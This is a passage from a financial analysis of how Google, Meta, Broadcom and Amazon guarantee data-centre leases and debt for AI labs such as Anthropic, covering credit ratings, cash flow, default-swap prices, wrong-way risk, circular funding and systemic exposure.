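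Meta has also published the main facts: the initial rent, the renewal options, and the guarantee's period and starting threshold. A careful lender can use them to make its own estimate of the payment, but they don't show whether Meta's estimate later changes. Moody's wants companies to report material changes in that estimate even when a payment is not probable, because a rising estimate would be an early warning that the campus was losing value. As long as renewal stays uncertain, a company could go many years without giving that warning.

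A rating agency does not have to accept the accounting figure. Moody's says it may add its own estimate to a company's debt, based on whether it expects the company to renew the lease or pay the guarantee. In the example above, it might add roughly $11 billion for Hyperion before discounting. Keeping a guarantee off the balance sheet therefore does not reliably protect a company's rating, although it may delay the effect until nearer the start of the lease.

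### The guarantors' ratings

Most of these companies could fall several notches and still be investment grade. The table shows the ratings Moody's gave them on 23 February 2026 and how many notches each would have to fall to become junk.

| Company | Rating | Outlook | Notches above junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa | Stable | 10 |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | Stable | 8 |
| Meta | Aa3 | Stable | 7 |
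| Amazon | A1 | Positive | 6 |
| Oracle | Baa2 | Negative | 2 |

A positive or negative outlook shows which way an agency thinks a rating is more likely to move. Amazon's positive outlook suggests that a hyperscaler can add leases without hurting its rating if its earnings grow fast enough.

A guarantor's downgrade would affect the debt it backs more when the two ratings are close. S&P rated the Hyperion debt only one notch below Meta, so a downgrade of Meta would probably lower the debt's rating too. River Bend's BBB- bonds are rated so far below Alphabet that Alphabet could lose a notch or two without making the bonds much riskier.

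The debt backed by Oracle's leases is the closest to losing its investment-grade rating. Oracle's credit rating caps the rating of the debt on any building it rents for OpenAI, so a two-notch downgrade of Oracle could turn that debt into junk even if the building opened on time and Oracle paid its rent every month. Some insurers and pension funds might then have to sell the debt.

Broadcom could have more at stake than Alphabet in a single customer's default. Its support for the two Anthropic vehicles could exceed $80 billion if the October deal has the same split as the June one, and its revenue is much smaller than Alphabet's. After a default, Broadcom would take over chips, which lose value within a few years, while Google would take over leases on buildings that it could use for longer.

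### Alphabet's negative free cash flow

Alphabet's ordinary spending has weakened its finances much more than its guarantees have, because the guarantees have not yet required any large payments. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, was negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since the company went public, according to 张. In the third quarter it was about −$9.1 billion, after $51.4 billion of capital spending, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026).

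Analysts had expected a much smaller outflow, $2.7 billion, according to 信報's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said capital spending would rise significantly again in 2027. Before these results, analysts on average forecast free cash flow of −$3.6 billion in 2026 and −$30 billion in 2027, and a return to positive in 2028, according to 卜's *微软谷歌财报前信用市场拉响警报*. Free cash flow was $73 billion in 2025.

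Alphabet has covered the gap by borrowing and by selling shares. Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in the year to September, according to 信報. In the second quarter of 2026 it also raised about $49.5 billion from ordinary shares and preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary ones. Selling shares helps lenders because the company gets cash it does not have to repay.

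Alphabet can still easily pay its interest. Its second-quarter operating income, which excludes gains on its stake in Anthropic, was about 25 times its total interest cost, down from almost 90 times a year earlier. This decline is a better measure of the change in Alphabet's credit than the $70 million gain it recorded on its backstops that quarter.

According to 卜, Dan Sheehan, a portfolio manager at Telos Wealth Advisors, told reporters he was not worried about Alphabet's negative cash flow because the company could cut spending whenever it wanted. That argument was more convincing when Alphabet had fewer long-term contracts. Rijo puts Alphabet's purchase commitments at $924.4 billion in September, up from $707.0 billion in June. Most of the June total was for long-term supply agreements that generally run through 2030. If four-fifths of the September total fell due evenly by the end of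 2030, Alphabet would owe about $174 billion a year, compared with the roughly $169 billion a year its operations were generating in the first nine months of 2026.

Alphabet should have more cash by then, since Rijo also reports that the company has $567.7 billion of signed customer contracts not yet counted as revenue. But Alphabet can no longer cancel much of its spending. If a tenant defaulted in 2028, Google might have to pay the tenant's rent while still having to accept chips and servers from its own suppliers.

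### The price of default insurance

Rating agencies may take months to change a grade, but the price of a credit default swap (CDS) moves every day. The buyer of a CDS pays a yearly premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named company defaults. Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) reported in mid-October that the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies had reached record levels, though none of the companies had defaulted or signalled that it might.

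The price of five-year insurance on Alphabet's debt rose by as much as 5.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 84 on 29 October, the day after the company published its results, according to 信報. At that price, insuring $10 million of Alphabet's bonds cost $84,000 a year. The prices for Meta and Broadcom also rose. The next day, the price of insuring the debt of several large technology companies reached record highs after disappointing results from Intel and Amazon, according to 格隆汇's *对AI融资潮的恐慌再创新高 英特尔、亚马逊等债券违约保护成本飙升* (2026).

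The guarantees may have contributed to Alphabet's rise, but there is no way to tell how much, because investors learned about $98.5 billion of contingent commitments, up by about $23 billion in a quarter, at the same time as the weak results and the cash outflow. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence said bond investors were watching capital spending and when AI revenue would produce positive free cash flow. He said shareholders could gain enormously if Alphabet's investments succeeded, while bondholders would share the losses if they failed.

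Investors were more worried about companies with more debt. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) names Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies whose default insurance investors were buying. Some buyers already own the debt and want protection, so heavy demand can raise the price of the insurance even if the company's prospects have not changed.

A premium of 0.84% covers a 1.4% yearly chance that Alphabet defaults, if the insurer would lose 60% of the insured amount in a default. The true chance is probably much lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk. Still, 1.4% is 14 times the 0.1% assumed for a guarantor in the $1 billion loan example at the start.

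A guarantee from Google would still be very valuable at that price. Without it, lenders in the example expect to lose $30 million a year. With a full guarantee and a 1.4% chance that Google defaults, they expect to lose about $420,000 if Google's default is independent of the lab's. If Google defaulted only in years when the lab did too, the expected loss would be $8.4 million.

Alphabet pays for part of this protection through its own borrowing costs. If the guarantees led investors to demand an extra 0.05 percentage points of interest on its next $50 billion of bonds, Alphabet would pay $25 million more a year. If Alphabet charged a fee that covered only the expected losses on its backstops, its shareholders would bear that cost.

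## How the guarantees tie labs and cloud companies together

Google would lose money in several ways if Anthropic failed, and paying rent under its guarantees would probably be one of the smaller losses. Google also owns part of Anthropic, sells it cloud services, designs many of the chips it uses and competes with it for customers. Amazon has most of the same roles. These ties give both companies good reasons to help Anthropic get data centres. They also mean that Google would face other losses just when the landlords' lenders needed it to pay the rent.

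### Google's five roles

Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic when the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The stake was worth about $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Google had paid about $33 billion for the stake, including $10 billion for shares bought alongside the offering.

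Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses them. That averages about $16.5 billion a year. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). At that pace, that average would be about 13% of Google Cloud's annual revenue.

Google's income from designing Anthropic's chips is harder to measure because Alphabet includes sales of TPU systems in its cloud revenue without giving a separate figure. Alphabet's inventory, which is mainly TPU hardware and consumer devices, rose from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026, a sign that the TPU business was growing fast.

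Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude for business customers, but Google also sells Claude through its cloud marketplace and keeps a fee. According to Lichtenberg, marketplaces run by Google, Amazon and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's sales from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

Google's fifth role is guarantor. It had signed $48.0 billion of data-centre backstops by September. Sean notes that Google does not name the tenants, so Anthropic's share of the total is not public. Even if Anthropic were the only tenant, the most Google could owe would be about a third of what its Anthropic shares were worth.

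Google has also promised more money if Anthropic meets certain targets. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), any shares Google bought at the offering would reduce what was left under a linked agreement. Google bought the full $10 billion, so at most $20 billion should remain. Alphabet's June accounts list a $20.0 billion commitment to one unnamed private company, almost certainly Anthropic. The commitment depends on operational and financial milestones through 2030.

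### Amazon's investment and cloud contract

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Stake at the listing | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Value at $83 a share | $147bn | $161bn |
| Money invested | About $33bn | About $18bn |
| Further funding, with conditions | Up to $20bn | Up to $15bn |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $121.3bn to July 2033 | $110bn to April 2036 |
| Average per year | $16.5bn | $11.0bn |
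| Known guarantees of Anthropic's leases or debt | Several | None |

Amazon's stake understates its interest in Anthropic because Amazon also holds notes that can convert into shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note. At a share price of $83, a $1 million note with the lower conversion price would convert into shares worth almost $40 million. If Amazon could convert all its notes, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic, a holding worth about $289 billion. It cannot convert them all yet because the notes convert only while its stake is at or below 12%.

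Until Amazon converts its notes, they are debt, so in a bankruptcy Amazon's claim on them would rank ahead of shareholders. This gives Amazon little protection because the remaining notes have a face value of only $3 billion to $8 billion, based on their conversion prices and the roughly 1.54 billion shares they would convert into.

Google or Broadcom backs the debt in all of Anthropic's large financings, and no Amazon guarantee has come to light in any of them. Amazon may have made smaller promises that it did not have to disclose separately, but it needs guarantees less than Google does. It mostly sells Anthropic capacity in data centres that it builds or leases itself, so lenders to those buildings already rely on Amazon's credit. Google does this too, but it also guarantees other companies' buildings.

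The two approaches expose the companies to losses in different ways. If Anthropic stopped paying for capacity in an Amazon data centre, Amazon would have an idle building it had already paid for. If it stopped paying TeraWulf in Kentucky after Google's guarantee had begun, Google would have to start paying for a building it had not financed. The economic loss could be much the same, but Amazon's spending would already be in its accounts.

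### Wrong-way risk

A guarantee protects lenders only if the guarantor can still pay when the lab cannot. The danger that both weaken together is called wrong-way risk. In the $1 billion loan example at the start, the lab had a 5% chance of default each year and the guarantor 0.1%, so the chance of both in the same year was 0.005% if the two risks were independent. If they are correlated, the chance is

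p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two default probabilities and ρ is the correlation between the defaults. With a correlation of 0.1, this gives

0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.00689 = 0.00074

or about 0.074%, which is 15 times higher. The table shows the effect on lenders who would lose 60% of the loan if both companies defaulted.

| Default correlation | Chance that both default in a year | Share of the guarantor's defaults that coincide with the lab's | Lenders' expected yearly loss |
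|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 5% | $30,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.019% | 19% | $113,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.039% | 39% | $237,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.074% | 74% | $443,000 |
| 0.138 | 0.100% | 100% | $600,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 between the guarantor's defaults and the lab's is close to the maximum. The guarantor defaults so rarely that the correlation cannot exceed about 0.138, which it would reach if the guarantor defaulted only in years when the lab did too. At 0.1, almost three-quarters of the guarantor's defaults fall in those years. That is probably too high for Google, which could also fail because its advertising business collapsed. It is more plausible for Broadcom, whose growth depends heavily on AI chips.

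Even in the last row, the guarantee removes 98% of the $30 million a year that lenders would otherwise expect to lose. Wrong-way risk is therefore a weak reason to reject Google's guarantee, though it is a better reason not to treat several guaranteed loans as separate risks. For example, one event could hurt all of an investor's bonds from five data centres if Google backs all five tenants and Anthropic is the customer behind each one.

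A joint downgrade is also much more likely than a joint default. If Anthropic defaulted, rating agencies would immediately reconsider Google's and Broadcom's ratings, and the price of the guaranteed debt could fall even if every payment arrived on time. Investors who had to sell at the lower price would take a loss that those who could wait would avoid.

### An Anthropic default in Google's accounts

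Google's loss would depend on why Anthropic failed. Anthropic might lose its customers to better models from other labs, in which case demand for computing capacity would stay strong, or it might fail because businesses everywhere had cut their spending on AI. The table gives rough figures for both cases, assuming that every signed backstop covers a building Anthropic uses, all the buildings are open, and the rent Google guarantees is spread evenly over ten years.

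| Effect on Google | Anthropic fails alone | General AI slump |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its Anthropic shares | −$147bn | −$147bn |
| Cloud sales in the first year | −$4bn (capacity idle for three months) | −$12bn (three-quarters idle all year) |
| Guaranteed rent in the first year | About $0 (Google uses or sublets the sites) | −$5bn |
| Sales and rent together | −$4bn | −$17bn |

The largest loss by far would be on the shares. Writing them down would not cost Google any cash, but it would sharply reduce Alphabet's reported profit. Gains on shares, mostly in Anthropic and SpaceX, made up $99.0 billion of its $138.8 billion pre-tax profit in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, share values fell and Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on them. 凤凰网 reports that net profit was 25% lower than a year earlier, even though revenue was 25% higher.

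Lost cloud sales would hurt Google more in practice, because it would still have to pay for the buildings and chips bought to serve Anthropic. It would also lose its fees for selling Claude and some future sales of TPUs. If Anthropic alone failed, some of its customers would probably switch to Gemini, and Google might recover much of this revenue. But in a slump, other cloud customers would be cutting back too, so the $12 billion covers only part of Google's losses.

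If Anthropic failed, the backstops would give Google the right to take over buildings or, in some cases, to end its support with a termination payment. The buildings would be useful if Anthropic alone had failed, but in a slump Google would be competing with other landlords for tenants.

Alphabet could pay $17 billion. Its operations were generating cash at a rate of about $169 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026, but it was already spending more than they brought in. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter alone (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In a slump, it would have to borrow at higher rates and sell shares at lower prices, or cut construction. Cutting construction would reduce orders at Broadcom, which might be paying out on its own guarantees.

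### Is Anthropic's demand financed by its suppliers?

Critics call these arrangements circular. Suppose Google pays Anthropic $10 billion for new shares, and Anthropic spends the money on Google's cloud services. Google reports $10 billion of revenue and owns the shares, but no outside customer has paid anything. If investors treat the revenue as a sign of strong demand, they may pay more for Anthropic's shares, and Google then also reports a gain on its stake.

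The suppliers' money covers only part of what Anthropic has promised to spend with them. The table compares each supplier's investments and further funding with Anthropic's minimum purchases.

| Supplier | Supplier's money, including conditional funding | Anthropic's commitment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $53bn | $121.3bn | 44% |
| Amazon | $33bn | $110.0bn | 30% |
| Broadcom | $42bn | $125.2bn | 34% |
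| Total | $128bn | $356.5bn | 36% |

These shares are on the high side, because Anthropic may have spent some of the early investments before the current contracts began and may never meet the conditions for the rest. The other $228 billion or more has to come from customers or investors who do not sell Anthropic anything. The circular funding is therefore large enough to inflate demand for a few years but not to sustain it without real customers.

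So far Anthropic has hardly needed the suppliers' cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion, had spent only about $10 billion of it, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers were paying for most of the computing capacity Anthropic was using. The dispute is about the capacity it has ordered for later years.

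Those orders are much firmer than Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered, which is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The $475 billion of cloud commitments is 44 times that amount.

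If Anthropic's annualized revenue dropped by 30% from its third-quarter level, to about $48 billion, and payments averaged the $105 billion a year due through 2030, the company would be short by $57 billion a year before paying its staff. The roughly $190 billion of cash from its June balance and the share offering would cover the shortfall for a little over three years. If revenue doubled instead, it would exceed the payments by about $31 billion a year.

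Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Such contracts would give its landlords' lenders more certain revenue to rely on, as Meta's contracts did for CoreWeave's lenders. But $10.8 billion is a small start, and customers may be unwilling to commit for the 20 years that some of Anthropic's leases last.

Investors also can't easily see how much debt depends on Anthropic, because no single set of accounts shows the whole chain, even though each company may be following the rules. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf reports the notes, Google reports its backstop as part of a total, and Fluidstack is a private company. Anthropic's own commitments appear in its prospectus. "Hidden leverage" is a slight exaggeration, since the main numbers are public, but an investor has to find them in several filings and avoid counting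 the same rent twice.

### Does support from suppliers keep computing capacity growing?

The strongest argument for these ties is that they let a young company build much more than it could finance alone. Epoch AI argues that finance is therefore unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast the leading labs add computing capacity. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for the programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was still small. Epoch AI expects later deals to become larger and cheaper as lenders see the first payments arrive.

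Evidence from the following months supports the prediction of larger deals better than the prediction of cheaper ones. In October, banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another Broadcom-backed vehicle. But CoreWeave had to pay a wider spread in August than it had first offered, and it paid more in December than in March to borrow against Meta's contracts. TeraWulf was still trying to sell its Kentucky bonds in December to investors who had become choosier about AI debt.

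The guarantors' ability to pay could become the next limit on borrowing. The June programme is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. At the June vehicle's cost of up to $34.5 million per megawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom backed 87% of that, as it did in June, it would guarantee about $600 billion in total. Less would be outstanding at any one time, because Anthropic and other labs would repay the early debt before Broadcom signed the last guarantees. But the amount would still be far more than Broadcom has guaranteed so far, and lenders would eventually doubt whether Broadcom could pay.

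Labs would then have to borrow more on their own credit, find other guarantors or build more slowly. Epoch AI limits its claim to the near term, and the evidence for that period is strong. By 2028, whether finance limits growth will depend much more on how fast the labs' revenue has grown.

Another argument for these links is that a supplier can reuse what it takes over, at least while computing capacity is scarce. If Anthropic left a building, Google could move straight in, whereas a pension fund that seized it would need months to find a tenant.

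### Lucent, Nortel and Enron

Telecoms equipment makers did something similar around 2000, when Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telephone and internet companies that used it to buy Lucent and Nortel equipment. When investors stopped funding those customers, many went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost the loans and future sales at the same time. Some critics of AI finance also mention Enron, an energy company that used special-purpose vehicles to conceal losses before it collapsed in 2001.

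| Company | What it promised | Where the cash came from | What investors could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | About $8bn of loans and guarantees for customers, 2000 | Largely Lucent | Totals in its annual report | More than $3bn set aside for unpaid loans and bills |
| Nortel | About $3bn of customer financing, 2000 | Largely Nortel | Totals in its annual report | Revenue fell by about 40% in 2001 |
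| Enron | Its own shares, to support vehicles called the Raptors | Largely Enron | Obscure footnotes | Nearly $1bn of losses concealed for a time |
| Google | $48.0bn of signed backstops, September 2026 | Outside lenders | Totals, without tenants' names | No large payment so far |
| Broadcom | Possibly more than $80bn of guarantees, and up to $42bn of loans | Outside lenders, except for the $42bn | Main terms | No large payment so far |

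Lucent's promises were worth about a quarter of its yearly revenue. Google's signed backstops are about 9% of Alphabet's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace, so the comparison is weak for Google. It is much stronger for Broadcom, whose guarantees may already exceed its revenue for the 2025 financial year, about $64 billion. However, Broadcom's sales have grown since then, and the chips will not all arrive until at least 2027. Broadcom has also agreed to accept notes as rent, which would make it a direct lender to its customer, as Lucent was.

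Many of the customers Lucent lent to were building networks far ahead of any paying traffic, whereas Anthropic already had $68 billion of annualized revenue and could not always get enough computing capacity. But its commitments are based on revenue continuing to grow quickly. Telephone traffic also grew after 2000, but too slowly to pay for the networks companies had built.

Lucent and Nortel were hurt less by bad loans than by falling sales. Lucent's yearly revenue dropped from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $12 billion in 2002, a far larger loss than the money it set aside for its customers' debts. Broadcom could also lose more from falling sales than from its guarantees. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom might recover a good part of what it paid on the guarantees by reselling the chips, but it would be selling them to customers who would otherwise buy new ones.

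The comparison with Enron is mostly unfair. Enron's chief financial officer earned millions from running partnerships that did business with Enron. The Raptor vehicles existed largely to keep losses on Enron's investments out of its reported results. Nothing published about the Google, Meta or Broadcom deals suggests anything like that. Their vehicles own real buildings and chips, independent lenders provide the money, and the guarantors publish at least the main figures.

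The comparison does hold for the TeraWulf warrants that Google pledged to Lake Mariner's noteholders, which have the same weakness as Enron's Raptors. The Raptors promised to cover Enron's losses, but their ability to pay depended mainly on the value of Enron's shares, so the protection disappeared when the shares fell along with Enron's investments. Google's promise to pay rent is much better protection, because Google can pay the rent out of advertising revenue.

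### What the suppliers gain in influence

Google's shares give it almost no formal say in how Anthropic is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Google's Class N shares generally gain votes only if Google sells them to a buyer unconnected with it. A company controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors.

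Funding conditions give the suppliers more practical influence. Rijo reports that Google's further funding can depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon's depends partly on computing capacity. If Anthropic missed its revenue targets, Google could withhold money when Anthropic most needed it. Anthropic therefore has a reason to put revenue growth ahead of other aims, including safety, that it might otherwise favor. The published contracts leave out the revenue targets, the capacity units and the price of each group of chips, so nobody outside the companies knows how demanding the targets are.

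Google also has step-in rights, which would matter most in a crisis. If it took over the lease of a building full of Anthropic's equipment, it would be both landlord and competitor, and Anthropic would have to negotiate with it to stay. Google would not obviously gain from pushing Anthropic out, because its shares in Anthropic would probably lose far more value than the building was worth. But it could use its position to ask for better prices or a larger order for TPUs.

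Many commentators assume that Google offers backstops to sell more TPUs. Google has an obvious incentive to do so, and its backstops grew in the same months as its TPU sales. But the public versions of the contracts omit so many commercial terms that it is hard to establish whether any guarantee requires Anthropic to use Google's chips. Anthropic also uses chips from several other suppliers, so any such requirement has not tied it to TPUs alone.

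Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as at once investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices on their marketplaces, and they may put their own needs, or those of rival labs they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The prospectus is good evidence that the cloud companies could misuse their position, but neither it nor Khan's remark shows that they have.

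A supplier with too much influence over a customer may also have to return loan repayments if the customer goes bankrupt. American law lets a bankrupt company recover certain payments it made to insiders in the previous year, compared with 90 days for ordinary creditors. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a telecoms start-up that went bankrupt in 2001. The bankruptcy court found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report more revenue. The court treated Lucent as an insider and ordered it to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months before the bankruptcy. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. Google therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason not to interfere in Anthropic's decisions.

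### Risks to insurers, private credit funds and banks

Most of the money at risk belongs to institutions that have no role in AI. Hyperion, the two Broadcom vehicles, the five Fluidstack projects and the Nexus campus have together raised or arranged about $156 billion of debt. Insurers, pension funds and private credit funds hold much of it, often because of a rating that depends on Google, Meta or Broadcom.

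The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* in March 2026. The paper describes such deals as "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work much like debt but mostly stay off the technology companies' balance sheets. It represents its authors' views, not necessarily the institution's, and warns that the deals strengthen the links between technology companies, insurers and private credit funds. Banks are exposed too, because they provide funding lines to the vehicles.

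The BIS analysis names three ways in which trouble could spread, and the deals for Anthropic and Meta offer examples of each:

1. A vehicle may be unable to refinance. TeraWulf's subsidiary has to replace much of its Lake Mariner debt in 2030, and Nexus needs bond buyers to repay its banks. If the bond market closed, the banks behind the $14 billion bridge loan could be left holding it for years.
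2. Private credit funds may pull back when conditions worsen. The Broadcom vehicles have commitments for all their money, but a developer that had signed a lease without arranging its loans could be left with an unfinished building.
3. Lenders may call on the guarantees. Google or Broadcom would then need cash in a bad market, and the price of all the other debt they support could fall.

In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England expected AI companies to rely more on debt. It similarly warned that deeper links with credit markets would increase lenders' losses if the value of AI companies fell sharply.

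Neither institution predicted a crisis, and the guarantees make losses less likely for most lenders. Suppose an insurer owns $1 billion of Broadcom-backed notes, Anthropic defaults, and the chips cover 40% of the debt. Broadcom owes the other $600 million, and the insurer loses nothing if Broadcom pays. If Broadcom also failed and paid only half of what it owed, the insurer would lose $300 million. The insurer would probably also own Broadcom's ordinary bonds and lose money on those.

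Regulators would find this danger hard to see from ratings alone, because a well-rated note and a well-rated corporate bond look like separate, safe investments. They would need to add up everything that depends on the same guarantor, including bonds, guaranteed notes and bank credit lines. Insurers can already do this for their own holdings, but doing it for the whole financial system would require better disclosure of which tenants and vehicles each guarantor supports. Alphabet, for example, publishes the total of its backstops but doesn't name the tenants or vehicles.
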